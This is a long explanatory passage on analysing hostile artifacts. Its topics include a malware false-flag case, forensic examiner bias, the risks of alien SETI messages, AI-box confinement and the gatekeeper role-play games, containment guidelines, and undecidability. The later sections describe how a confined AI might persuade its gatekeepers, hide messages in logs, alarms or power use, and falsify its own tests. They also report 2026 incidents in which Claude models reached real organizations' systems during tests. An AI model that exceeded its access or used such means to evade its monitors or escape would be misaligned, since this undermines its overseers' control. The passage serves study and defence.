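Kaspersky's analysts therefore checked the header entry by entry. As Securelist explains, a Rich header also records how many components each tool contributed. This one described a small program with three C++ source files, which was correct for the Lazarus sample but not for the wiper. The analysts then reconstructed the wiper's code and built it with Visual Studio 2010, the version its startup routine pointed to. The resulting header was completely different, with several entries for Visual Studio 2010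 where the malware's header had none.

The check worked because the header and the code should have agreed, and the code was much harder to fake. Nothing in the program depends on the header, so a forger can replace it freely. The startup routine has to run, so a forger would have had to rebuild the wiper with the old tools to make the routine match the header. The attackers could have done that, so a consistent file would not have proved that Lazarus wrote it.

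Exposing the forgery cleared Lazarus, but Cisco Talos concluded that the malware alone could not show who made it, and suggested that organizations with intelligence sources might know more. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six GRU officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* names two of them as developers of parts of Olympic Destroyer, though no court has tested these accusations. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment alleges that the hackers wrote the code to look like Lazarus's work.

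Securelist also suggested that the attack might have been partly an experiment on researchers. The malware did not delete its components, as if the attackers wanted people to find them. By reading the published analyses, the attackers could learn which false clues worked and make better ones next time. Public reports on a fixed artifact can give an attacker some of the feedback that a conversation would.

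### Background information and examiner bias

What analysts hear about a case before they open the file can also lead them to wrong conclusions. In 2021 Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror published the first study of reliability and bias among digital examiners, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*.

Sunde and Dror gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, which imitated the contents of an office computer, and told them to investigate a leak of confidential information. A control group received nothing else. The other three groups also received background information that suggested strong guilt, weak guilt or innocence. In the strong version the suspect had confessed, and in the weak one the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute. Sunde and Dror then counted how many of 11 selected traces each examiner reported.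 Some traces were in ordinary emails, chats and documents, and others took more searching, but none were complex.

No examiner found all 11. About a quarter found four or fewer, and two-thirds found between five and eight. The innocence group found the fewest. The weak-guilt group found significantly more, but the strong-guilt group found about as many as the control group, even though a confession seems much more incriminating than a wage dispute.

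Examiners given the same information also disagreed with each other. On the study's measure of agreement, 0.80 or more is strong and anything below 0.667 is inadequate. The two highest scores for observing traces were 0.51 in the strong-guilt group and 0.44 in the innocence group.

The 53 examiners were split into four groups of only about 13, so one or two unusually thorough examiners could shift a group's results. The experiment also used a single case. The low agreement within groups may be the more worrying finding, because hiding the background information would not fix it. Sunde and Dror recommended giving examiners only the information they need for the task and testing them with fake cases without telling them.

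### Linear sequential unmasking

Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner sees information. It began as a method for comparisons, such as matching a fingerprint from a crime scene to a suspect's. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the method limits how far the examiner may then revise the first analysis and requires the examiner to document any change.

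A linear approach to fingerprint comparison is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which an examiner who already has the suspect's print in view can start to see its features in a blurred print from the scene. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked the fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the Madrid train bombings. The Justice Department's inspector general found that circular reasoning had played a part in the error, and *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response.

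An expanded version covers more than comparisons. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) explains, experts receive only information relevant to their task and always start with the evidence itself, so a pathologist examines the body first. They then receive other information in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant it is.

Most of the evidence behind the method shows that context can change examiners' judgments. In an early study described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines, but still calls the research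 "in its infancy". These studies don't measure how much more accurate examiners become when a laboratory controls the order of information.

Critics also question how much harm context does. Open University's *CSI* notes that some of the studies were very small, lacked a control group or did not measure accuracy, and that a biased examiner may still reach the right answer. Others argue that context makes decisions more accurate because a confession, for example, is evidence of guilt.

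The researcher Bill Thompson answered the second argument with a mathematical model, which *Science, evidence, law, and justice* summarizes. Irrelevant context can lower the degree of resemblance that examiners require to declare a match. In the model, even a small drop in this threshold could greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. A court may also count the same evidence twice if it hears a confession and then a match that the confession helped to produce. Thompson's result depends on the model's assumptions, but it explains why information that is useful to a court can be harmful in a laboratory.

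Sequential unmasking is harder to apply to a computer than to a fingerprint. A drive may hold millions of files, so the examiner needs some idea of what to look for. SWGDE encourages examiners to talk to the person who requested the examination, because this makes useful results more likely. A laboratory could still limit what the examiner learns by having one person talk to the investigators and pass on only the dates, names and search terms that the examiner needs.

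The method also has the examiner start with the evidence itself because that is supposed to be safest, which may be wrong if someone prepared the evidence for the examiner. Kaspersky's analysts doubted the Lazarus fingerprint partly because of context, including North Korea's lack of a motive. Someone who had seen only the file would have had less reason to check the header. Sequential unmasking allows for this, because examiners may revise their first judgment after seeing the context, as long as they record the change. If the artifact may be hostile, it would make sense for them to note at the first stage which clues would have been easy to forge.

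## Proposals to decontaminate a message from space

Since the early 2000s, a few scientists and security experts have argued about whether a message from another civilization could harm the people or computers that receive it. Nobody has received one, so they rely on calculations and thought experiments. Astronomers who picked up such a message would know almost nothing about the sender and might wait centuries for an answer to a question. They would have less to go on than police examining a seized laptop, who usually know where it came from and can often question its owner.

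### Carrigan's proposal

The particle physicist Richard Carrigan wanted astronomers to treat a signal from space as a possible contaminant. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), he pointed out that scientists already recognize a remote risk of biological contamination from space, and suggested that signals found in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) might also contain harmful information. According to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), he had in mind something like the treatment of the first moon rocks. In 1969 NASA sealed the rocks in a special laboratory and exposed animals and plants to lunar material to check for harm. A message is harder to test this way because it can only persuade someone who understands it.

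According to *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018), Carrigan suggested studying messages on isolated, quarantined machines. This would have been a big change from the SETI@home project, which since 1999 had been sending data from a radio telescope to millions of volunteers' personal computers for processing.

Carrigan's follow-up paper, published in 2006, described two dangers. One was a virus that takes over the receiving computer, a warning that *Little green hackers* (Amos, 2005) had quoted before the paper came out. The other was an open message that supplies software nobody can understand, or instructions for building a machine to read the rest of the message. In either case, the damage might happen before anyone noticed and switched off the power.

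Carrigan thought the precautions should depend partly on the size of the message. Space.com's *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses* (2003) reports that he would have taken few precautions with a message of less than 100 kilobytes that repeated about every ten seconds. Larger messages worried him more. They would almost certainly arrive compressed, with instructions for unpacking them, and Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes his warning that a message could easily be too large for its intent to be apparent. But size is a poor guide to danger, since Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in 2003, was 376 bytes long.

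Many experts were unimpressed by the idea. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called it a "bizarre movie-plot threat" in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat* (2005). Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, told Space.com that radio searches average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which erases any detailed message. This averaging protects the search, but astronomers who found a signal would surely look for its content afterward.

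### Leech's calculation

Marcus Leech, a computer security expert who had helped oversee security work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, quantified the virus scenario in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*. His assumptions were generous to the attacker. He assumed that the aliens have worked out that human computers use binary code, eight-bit bytes and memory addresses of about 32 bits, that they can send about 10 kilobytes a second, and that the astronomers record every bit.

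Leech considered an attack called a buffer overflow. A program often sets aside a block of memory, the buffer, for incoming data. If it doesn't check how much data arrives, an oversized message overwrites the neighboring memory, which may hold the return address, the location of the computer's next instructions. An attacker who replaces the return address with the location of the message can make the computer run the message as a program.

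In the same attempt, the attacker has to guess both how the program arranges its memory, which determines where in the message the new address must go, and where in memory the message will end up. Leech allowed for 10^8 possible arrangements and about 10^9 addresses, so each blind attempt has about a one in 10^17 chance of success.

Leech's shortest attempts are 256 bytes long. Sending 10^17 of them, or 2.56 × 10^19 bytes, would take about 81 million years at 10 kilobytes a second. On average, the attacker would succeed in half that time. Sending the same number of his longest attempts, which are 4,096 bytes, would take about 1.3 billion years.

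Even then, the attacker has only redirected the computer to the message, which must also contain a working virus for a processor the aliens have never seen. Leech assumed that the virus would need 800 bytes, half for spreading and half for destruction, and guessed that 10^9 sequences of that length would work. He put the number of possible sequences at about 10^2000, but each byte has 256 possible values, so the correct number is 256^800, or about 10^1927.

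| Quantity | Leech's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Possible 800-byte sequences | 10^2000 | 10^1927 |
| Sequences for each one that works | 10^1991 | 10^1918 |
| Attempts for each success, including the memory guesses | 10^2008 | 10^1935 |

The correction makes success about 10^73 times more likely, but still hopelessly unlikely. Leech's guess of 10^9 working viruses is probably also far too low, because a shorter virus would work with any filler after it. Even if one particular virus the length of Slammer would work and the other 424 bytes could be anything, a random sequence would start with that virus only about once in 10^905 attempts.

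A clever sender would try programs for plausible kinds of computer rather than transmit random bytes, which could make success far more likely. But the sender would still have to guess the processor, the operating system and the network protocols, without ever learning which guesses were right. Hackers on Earth can study a copy of the target program or watch how it responds. A sender 50 light years away would have to rely on 50-year-old broadcasts, and the attack would take another 50 years to arrive. This lack of feedback supports Leech's conclusion better than any of his exact figures do.

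In Gizmodo's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?*, Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student in astronomy at Berkeley, said that aliens who knew his group's software very well might cause a buffer overflow. The software never decoded or executed incoming signals, but it also didn't check them as strictly as a careful programmer would check data from the internet. Siemion added that the aliens would do better to attack satellite ground stations or mobile phones.

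### Messages that explain how to run them

Leech's odds assume that the sender has to guess how human computers work, which is unnecessary if the sender tells the reader how to run a program. A commenter on the Centauri Dreams article thought a working virus would be strong evidence that a signal had not come from aliens. The commenter found a Trojan horse, a harmful program that people choose to run, much more plausible.

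*All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) explains how a sender could teach a programming language to strangers. The sender starts with sums that contain an unknown symbol, such as 1 ? 1 = 2, 1 ? 2 = 3 and 2 ? 2 = 4, and the reader works out that the symbol means addition. Similar examples introduce symbols for comparing numbers, choosing between two steps, storing values and defining reusable procedures. These are enough to write programs of any complexity. The reader then writes an interpreter, software that carries out the operations on an ordinary computer. Paul Fitzpatrick, then at MIT, developed Cosmic OS, a full language along these lines that is built from four basic symbols.

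A friendly sender would also have good reasons to include programs. McConnell's example is a photograph of the Earth that takes up 27 megabytes uncompressed and about 0.4 megabytes heavily compressed. The compressed version looks like random numbers to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it, so the sender has to supply the method. Programs can also explain things compactly. McConnell estimates that a simulation of the 1,000 most significant objects in the sender's solar system would need less than 100 kilobytes. Astronomers could therefore infer little about the sender's intentions from the presence of code.

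The interpreter offers some protection because the alien program can do only what it allows. If the interpreter only does arithmetic and displays the results, the program can't reach a network unless the interpreter has a flaw. But a running program could look for flaws much more effectively than Leech's distant attacker, because it could try something, check the result and try again. It could also respond to its user immediately, which would make a signal that had been fixed for centuries interactive.

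A message can also do harm without running on a computer, if people believe it or act on it. Carrigan seems to have had this in mind when he joked that astronomers might have to behave like Odysseus, putting wax in the programmers' ears and tying the chief astronomer to the receiving tower before she listened. In the Greek story, Odysseus is tied up while he hears the sirens, and the sailors steering the ship can't hear them. Separating the roles this way guards against persuasion rather than viruses.

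### Hippke and Learned's argument

The astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argued that no quarantine could make a complex message completely safe. They first distinguished messages that people can study on paper from those that need a computer.

Their example of a printable message comes from the SETI Decrypt Challenge, a puzzle of 1,902,341 bits encoding black and white pixels. Once someone has worked out the layout, they can print the result and study it away from any computer. The only remaining danger is what the message means. For instance, a threat to blow up the sun tomorrow could cause panic even if false, and a longer text might demoralize a whole culture.

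Some messages may contain huge diagrams, algorithms or compressed data. Nobody could carry out billions of decompression steps by hand, so a computer has to run the sender's instructions. Hippke and Learned point out that the typesetting system scientists use for equations is a full programming language, so a file of equations can contain a program.

Hippke and Learned then imagine a message presented as a gift from friends. It contains a galactic library in the form of an AI, with instructions for running it. A small government group keeps the message secret and runs the AI on a computer on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy it. This setup resembles an AI box, in which people confine an AI and communicate with it only through a narrow channel. Hippke and Learned cite earlier work on such boxes as evidence that a sufficiently intelligent AI would persuade people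 to let it out.

The researchers have to talk to the AI to learn anything from it. It offers a cure for cancer in return for 10 percent more computing power. Accepting seems reasonable, but it begins a trade with no clear limit. The cure might turn out to be a design for tiny machines that nobody understands, which the researchers would have to build and release. Even if they refused as a group, the AI could approach a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer. It could also say that its box is causing it terrible pain, which would make some people doubt that they should keep it there.

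Outside pressure could also build if someone leaks the secret and people campaign for the AI's release on religious or philosophical grounds. If the campaign wins over a majority, a democratic government may have to give in. A dictatorship could hold out longer, but Hippke and Learned expect it to fall eventually.

Each step is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. The argument also applies to only some complex messages, since a compressed encyclopedia needs a computer but can't bargain with a guard. The imagined researchers also let the AI say anything to its guards. A strict output limit, such as a choice among a few prepared answers, would prevent it from making personal offers, but the researchers would also learn much less.

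### Whether a small risk must end in escape

Hippke and Learned conclude that if the AI has any chance of escaping in each period, it will eventually escape. This is correct if the risk stays the same and the study never ends. With a risk of p each year, the chance that the AI is still confined after n years is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. At 1 percent a year, the chance of escape is about 63 percent after a century and more than 99 percent after five centuries.

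The conclusion doesn't follow if the risk falls quickly enough. Suppose it is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that. The risk is never zero, but the chance that the AI ever escapes is just under 2 percent. Permanent confinement remains possible if no single year's risk is 100 percent and the yearly risks add up to a finite total. A slower fall may not be enough. If the risk in year n is 1 percent divided by n, the yearly risks add up without limit and escape is eventually certain, though the chance of it happening in the first million years is only about 13 percent.

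Ending the study also limits the risk. If the chance of escape is 1 percent a year, a five-year study carries a total risk of about 4.9 percent, provided the researchers then destroy the AI and every copy of the message. Hippke and Learned accept that this might be possible if only one place received the message, and only once. If the signal repeats, other people can record it and start their own studies.

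It's hard to say whether the risk would fall in practice. The researchers would fix flaws and learn from mistakes, but the AI would learn about its keepers, and a public campaign might grow. Hippke and Learned's political argument implies that the risk would rise.

Hippke and Learned's main claim, that a complex message cannot be decontaminated with certainty, is quite modest, because hardly any safety procedure works with certainty. They say that someone unwilling to accept any risk would have to destroy such a message, but they "strongly encourage" people to read it because they believe the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large. They also advise humanity to leave code out of its own transmissions and send text, images and music in simple formats that can be read without an advanced computer.

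### The 2026 Declaration of Principles

The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), an association of space experts based in Paris, has had principles for handling a detection since 1989. The latest version, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 June 2026. Boyle (2026) reports in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* that the IAA's full board ratified it and that it is the first major update in more than 15 years. The principles have no legal force (*How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, 2026).

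Under the declaration, discoverers should check a signal thoroughly, preferably with the help of other organizations using different instruments. They don't have to reveal these checks until they have confirmed the discovery. They should then promptly inform the public, the scientific community and the UN secretary-general. Their report should include the underlying data, the analysis and "any detected information content". They should store the data in at least two repositories in different locations, in a form that other scientists can use.

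Under one proposed rule, nobody would reply until the United Nations and similar bodies had led international consultations on whether to respond and what to say. The rule doesn't mention manipulation, but it would keep the sender from learning how people had reacted to the message. It would not stop anyone from running a program contained in the message and talking to it.

The declaration says that scientists should protect the evidence with tamper-proof records and "precautionary protocols", but it doesn't explain those protocols or set out a quarantine. The same phrase appears without explanation in the September 2025 draft, which Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) published in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* with an account of how they prepared it. As in a forensic laboratory, the rules mainly keep people from compromising the evidence, rather than protecting the analysts from it.

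Michael Garrett, the astrophysicist who led the revision, said of the risk, "I think the concern is legitimate," in an interview for *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026). He distinguished a plain tone, which contains no information, from a modulated signal, which can carry a message. Garrett thought researchers might study a downloaded message in quarantine, with no outside network connections. But if the message came from a very advanced civilization, he said, "There would probably always be a risk of external connections being made."

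Garrett acknowledged in the same interview that the new principles do not explicitly address this risk, but suggested that their instructions on storing data would indirectly reduce it. Those instructions would help prevent loss and tampering but would do little to protect anyone who reads the data, and keeping usable copies in several places gives more people the chance to run whatever is in them.

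### Signals that anyone can record

A quarantine would also be hard to enforce. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) explains that astronomers may not know at first whether a signal contains a message. They might start with a plain tone, later notice a weaker signal alongside it, and only then recover a series of symbols. Other observatories need to know where to look to confirm the detection, and after the announcement anyone with suitable equipment can record the signal. In most realistic cases, Garrett expects the data, or the means of getting them, to be widely available before anyone understands them.

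In a public exercise called A Sign in Space, organizers transmitted a simulated alien message and invited people to decode it. An online community of thousands extracted the signal within days but took another year to decode the image in it, a diagram of amino acids. With a real message, that year would leave plenty of time for copies to spread. Garrett argues that companies and governments would also compete to decode it first, and that companies would have no obligation to share what they found.

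Garrett worries less about hostile aliens than about people misreading a harmless message, acting on a wrong translation or running instructions they don't understand. AI systems could make such mistakes harder to spot. A model trained only on human languages and images might produce a fluent, consistent translation that reflects its training more than the signal, and readers could come to believe something the sender never said.

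Garrett calls Hippke and Learned's paper the strongest case that a message could be technically dangerous, but he rejects leaving a message unread. He wants openness to remain the default, because independent access to the data helps people catch errors and false claims. Since nobody can take back a message once copies have spread widely, however, he asks whether scientists should separate the decision that a signal is real from the decision about how to handle its content. Under the declaration, they currently publish both in the same report.

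## The AI box and the human gatekeeper

Hippke and Learned's AI on the moon is in an extreme version of an AI box. A more ordinary box would be an isolated computer with a text terminal. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 that people could confine very capable machines and still study and use what they produced. The operators of a box could inspect the AI, switch it off and run it again, so they would know far more about it than astronomers would know about the sender of a message. But someone would have to read its output. The gatekeeper, the person who talks to a confined AI and has the power to release it, might be persuaded to let it out.

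### Confining an oracle

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. People could ask it for a proof or a medical treatment without giving it a robot or an internet connection. But its answers can still affect the world if people act on them, and the three researchers found considerable challenges even with this narrow approach. Some later designs try to limit an oracle's motive to persuade, or how much it can say.

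*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. The protocol ranks channels by how much information they carry and restricts people to "safe questions". It also guards against steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking output. In a very strict box, the AI would answer only a few yes or no questions, and the system would shuffle the answers before anyone saw them, presumably so the AI couldn't use their order to send a message.

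Yampolskiy hoped that confinement might delay harm from a very powerful AI, but thought people should never let such an AI out. His later paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes restricted environments and automatic shut-offs as "at best temporary safety measures".

### The rules of the game

In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who were sure that nothing an AI could say would make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat while one of them played the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed to get out.

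The players in the first two games agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules, under which the AI player may lie and use any argument but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release doesn't count. The AI player also can't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a complex blueprint for a tiny factory, although a real AI could escape that way.

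The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may argue illogically, drop out of character or simply refuse to be convinced. Consulting friends is against the rules. The AI player decides the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that the AI has supplied one, and the gatekeeper can't object that it killed the patients. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can skip ahead a week.

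Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent people from reading the winning argument, deciding that it would not have worked on them, and concluding that they were safe.

### Wins and losses

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out, and he played three more games against them. He won the first, lost the other two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

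Others have played the game since. According to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Justin Corwin played 26 games, approaching the gatekeepers himself and setting no time limit.

A forum member called Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013 and tried again later that year. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage had tightened the rules so that the gatekeeper could no longer do other things during the game or answer every message with a single letter. A third person read the log of the AI's win and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. The losing gatekeeper was at first unsure about the decision to release the AI and later disowned it, which would probably have been too late with a real AI.

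Tuxedage then played twice more as the AI, to find out whether the win had been luck, and lost both times.

A more recent account is Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch could not imagine losing to someone of roughly equal ability. They played against a housemate called Ra, who typed from another room. The game ran well past the two-hour limit, and Datawitch released the AI.

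| AI player | Games | Conditions | Times released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | AI player pays $10 or $20 if he loses | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars if he or she loses | 1 |
| Corwin | 26 | No time limit | Many, but not all |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 4 | Gatekeepers paid to play the later games | 1 |
| Ra | 1 | No money at stake | 1 |

### How much the games prove

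One genuine win is enough to refute the claim that no human could ever talk a determined gatekeeper into opening the box. The games provide very little evidence about how often this would happen. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, his three wins would give a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 percent for the true success rate.

The gatekeepers were not a random sample. Yudkowsky initially played only people who favored boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. Later opponents offered to play because they were curious. A reader of Datawitch's account who had won as gatekeeper suggested that reports of games may also be unrepresentative, because a gatekeeper who wins as expected has little to write about. Tuxedage, who had an interest in making the AI's wins look impressive, wrote that gatekeepers should win by default.

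The gatekeepers also knew that typing the release would not endanger anyone. Two of the three who stood to lose thousands of dollars held out. The third said he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a serious outside reason to win, and he still supported boxing. But a real AI could offer real benefits, such as a cure, so higher stakes would not necessarily make gatekeepers more stubborn.

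Secrecy makes the wins hard to interpret. Outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper found the AI's case convincing, wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, or took a bribe. Another reader of Datawitch's account suggested that a trusted person could read the log and publicly answer only a few such questions, which would put an output limit on the experiment itself. Publishing the whole log could change the game, because players might avoid personal subjects and a gatekeeper would have more reason to fear looking foolish.

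Finally, a human played the AI. Datawitch argued that this makes the wins more worrying, because a superintelligent AI would be far more capable and could keep trying for much longer than an afternoon. But a real laboratory could let gatekeepers take breaks, consult colleagues and run their own tests, and it could require several people to agree. If three gatekeepers each had a 60 percent chance of giving in, and their decisions were independent, all three would give in about 22 percent of the time. In practice the protection would be weaker, because an argument that convinces one of them may well convince the others.

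Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. Controlled experiments with many participants now give better measurements of how persuasive AI systems are.

Companies have not kept their AI systems in boxes. As Datawitch noted, OpenAI and Google gave theirs internet access within months of launching them. But someone still has to decide whether a new model is safe to release, and that person may rely partly on reading what the model writes, which puts them in much the same position as a gatekeeper.

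### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treated the box as a place where developers would test and study an AI until they could make it safe by other means. The researchers expected that an advanced AI with almost any goal might try to gain resources, avoid being switched off and pass its tests, even by falsifying them.

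They sorted protective measures by how much trouble they cause the developers.

| Level | Cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Comparable to using a new software library | Virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeably slower or more difficult work | Stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; extra outside supervisors, tested with drills |
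| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes or no answers; running the AI entirely on encrypted data; a data center in a very inaccessible place |

Babcock and his colleagues thought competing developers would refuse heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. Developers who don't expect a breakthrough might accept only light containment. This would at least give them time to notice if they had built something more capable than planned, though a superintelligent AI would probably defeat it.

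The guidelines also advise developers to keep information that could help with manipulation away from the AI, including personal details about the staff and books on psychology or salesmanship. This conflicts with teaching an AI what people value, since that knowledge also helps it manipulate them. Such information would also be hard to keep from today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Developers could more realistically withhold details about particular staff members and the box itself.

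Only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. But the AI may try to trick them in extremely clever ways, and an employee might release it on principle. The AI might also get a message to someone outside the trained group who doesn't realize that plugging in a cable could let it out. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted laboratories to warn everyone who works near the AI about actions that could release it.

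### Combining different barriers

Babcock and his colleagues found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had a critical flaw in the previous two years. They therefore recommended using several kinds of barriers. For example, a developer could write the AI in a programming language that prevents common memory errors, use the operating system to restrict what the program can do, run everything in a virtual machine and disconnect the hardware from the internet.

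The barriers need to differ because similar ones tend to have similar weaknesses. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of getting through each of three barriers. If the barriers fail independently, the AI gets through all three 0.1 percent of the time. If the same flaw opens all three, the AI gets through 10 percent of the time, the same as with one barrier.

Different barriers also give the developers time to notice an attack. A tripwire is a monitor that shuts the AI down when it detects something suspicious, such as code running where it shouldn't. It works best behind the first barrier, where the AI can't easily inspect it or switch it off. But developers who have seen many false alarms may start ignoring its alarms or disable it.

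Babcock and his colleagues had no equally developed defenses against an AI that persuades its gatekeeper, and noted that no one had yet explored countermeasures to the strategies used in Yudkowsky's game.

### Log files and alarms

In their earlier paper, Babcock and colleagues advised developers not to hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence. Above a still higher level, they wanted developers to handle even log files and performance figures "with great care". They didn't specify either level.

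Reading an AI's log can be risky because the AI influences what goes into it, just as a malware author chooses the file names and messages that appear in a sandbox report. An AI could also hide messages in images, or vary its calculations so that a graph of its power use carries a signal. Some futurists have imagined a log entry that takes over the mind of anyone who reads it. Babcock and his colleagues thought such attacks might seem unlikely and worried more about ordinary software flaws.

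Alarms raise the same problem. If an alarm displays the text that set it off, the AI can trigger it on purpose to send a message to staff who will be stressed and reading closely. The guidelines therefore suggest that alarms might need to censor details of what happened. For example, an alarm could show one of 16 preset codes, which would carry only four bits, plus anything the AI could convey through timing. The staff would then know less about what went wrong, so someone would eventually have to examine the full record, preferably under stricter rules and without the power to release the AI.

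### Air gaps and the integrity of tests

As Babcock and his colleagues pointed out, an air gap does not protect the integrity of tests. The AI and the tools that measure it often run on the same hardware. If the AI can alter those tools, it can make a failed test look like a pass without breaching the air gap. The developers may then release the AI themselves. Stuxnet deceived the operators at Natanz in a similar way.

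A trustworthy test needs secure logs, hardware that developers can fully restore, and isolation from other tests so that no information passes between them. The AI should also behave identically when developers rerun it with the same inputs, so any random choices must come from a known starting number. Developers can then replay a suspicious episode with extra monitoring, which gives them some of the advantages of a fixed artifact.

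### A limit on predicting harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can correctly determine in advance, for every possible program, whether it will do harm. This limits how far developers can rely on checking an AI beforehand instead of keeping it in a box.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is deciding whether a given program will stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can solve it. If someone had a perfect halting checker, they could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the checker's prediction, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

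Now suppose that a procedure called Harm could always tell whether a program, given a particular input, would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run T on I, without any access to the outside world.
2. If T stops, do something that harms people.

The first step is harmless, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I.

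Anyone with Harm could therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

The paper's title overstates the proof. The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but many individual programs are easy to judge, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. A checker can also decide whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

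A cautious checker could approve only programs that it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they call a machine containable only if the control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A laboratory that cares more about safety than convenience could accept the unnecessary blocking.

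Engineers already use formal verification, mathematical proof that a program has certain properties, for restricted systems such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and his colleagues acknowledge this but think such restrictions would make a superintelligent AI useless for problems like epidemics and climate change, where it would need to run arbitrary programs and take in data about the whole world. They may be right, but this is a judgment about usefulness and doesn't follow from the theorem. They also accept that approximate checks are possible, with some rate of error.

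The same reasoning applies to malware. If the second step of HaltHarm deletes the user's files, the proof shows that no scanner can recognize every destructive program. Sandboxes are still useful because they limit what a program can damage without requiring anyone to predict what it will do. The proof even treats a fully isolated computation as harmless, but an AI box is never fully isolated, because people read its output.

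### Test environments with an open connection

In 2026 a misconfiguration, a much simpler problem than undecidability, caused containment to fail in several cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during these tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected, so they could reach those systems without persuading a gatekeeper.

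Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also blamed the models, which tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and were willing to take harmful actions to complete their tasks. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond those tasks. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues described a similar hypothetical case, in which an AI playing *Super Mario Brothers* exploits bugs in the game, and then in the computer running it, only to get a higher score.

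The models' written reasoning also misled some of its readers. The models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation, and in July Anthropic reported that they had apparently attacked real targets because they believed this. After a closer investigation, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what a model said it believed. Anthropic also tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the most serious incident because they accepted the reasoning's claims that the environment was simulated and the harm was not real. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions, so a log can mislead the people and AI systems that check it even if it was not written to deceive them.

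## AI designs that limit the motive or the means to persuade

A box limits what an AI can reach, but an AI that would gain from its release still has a reason to persuade its gatekeeper to let it out. Some researchers have tried to remove that motive by changing how the AI earns its reward, the number that training teaches it to maximize. Others limit the AI's means of persuasion by restricting what it can say.

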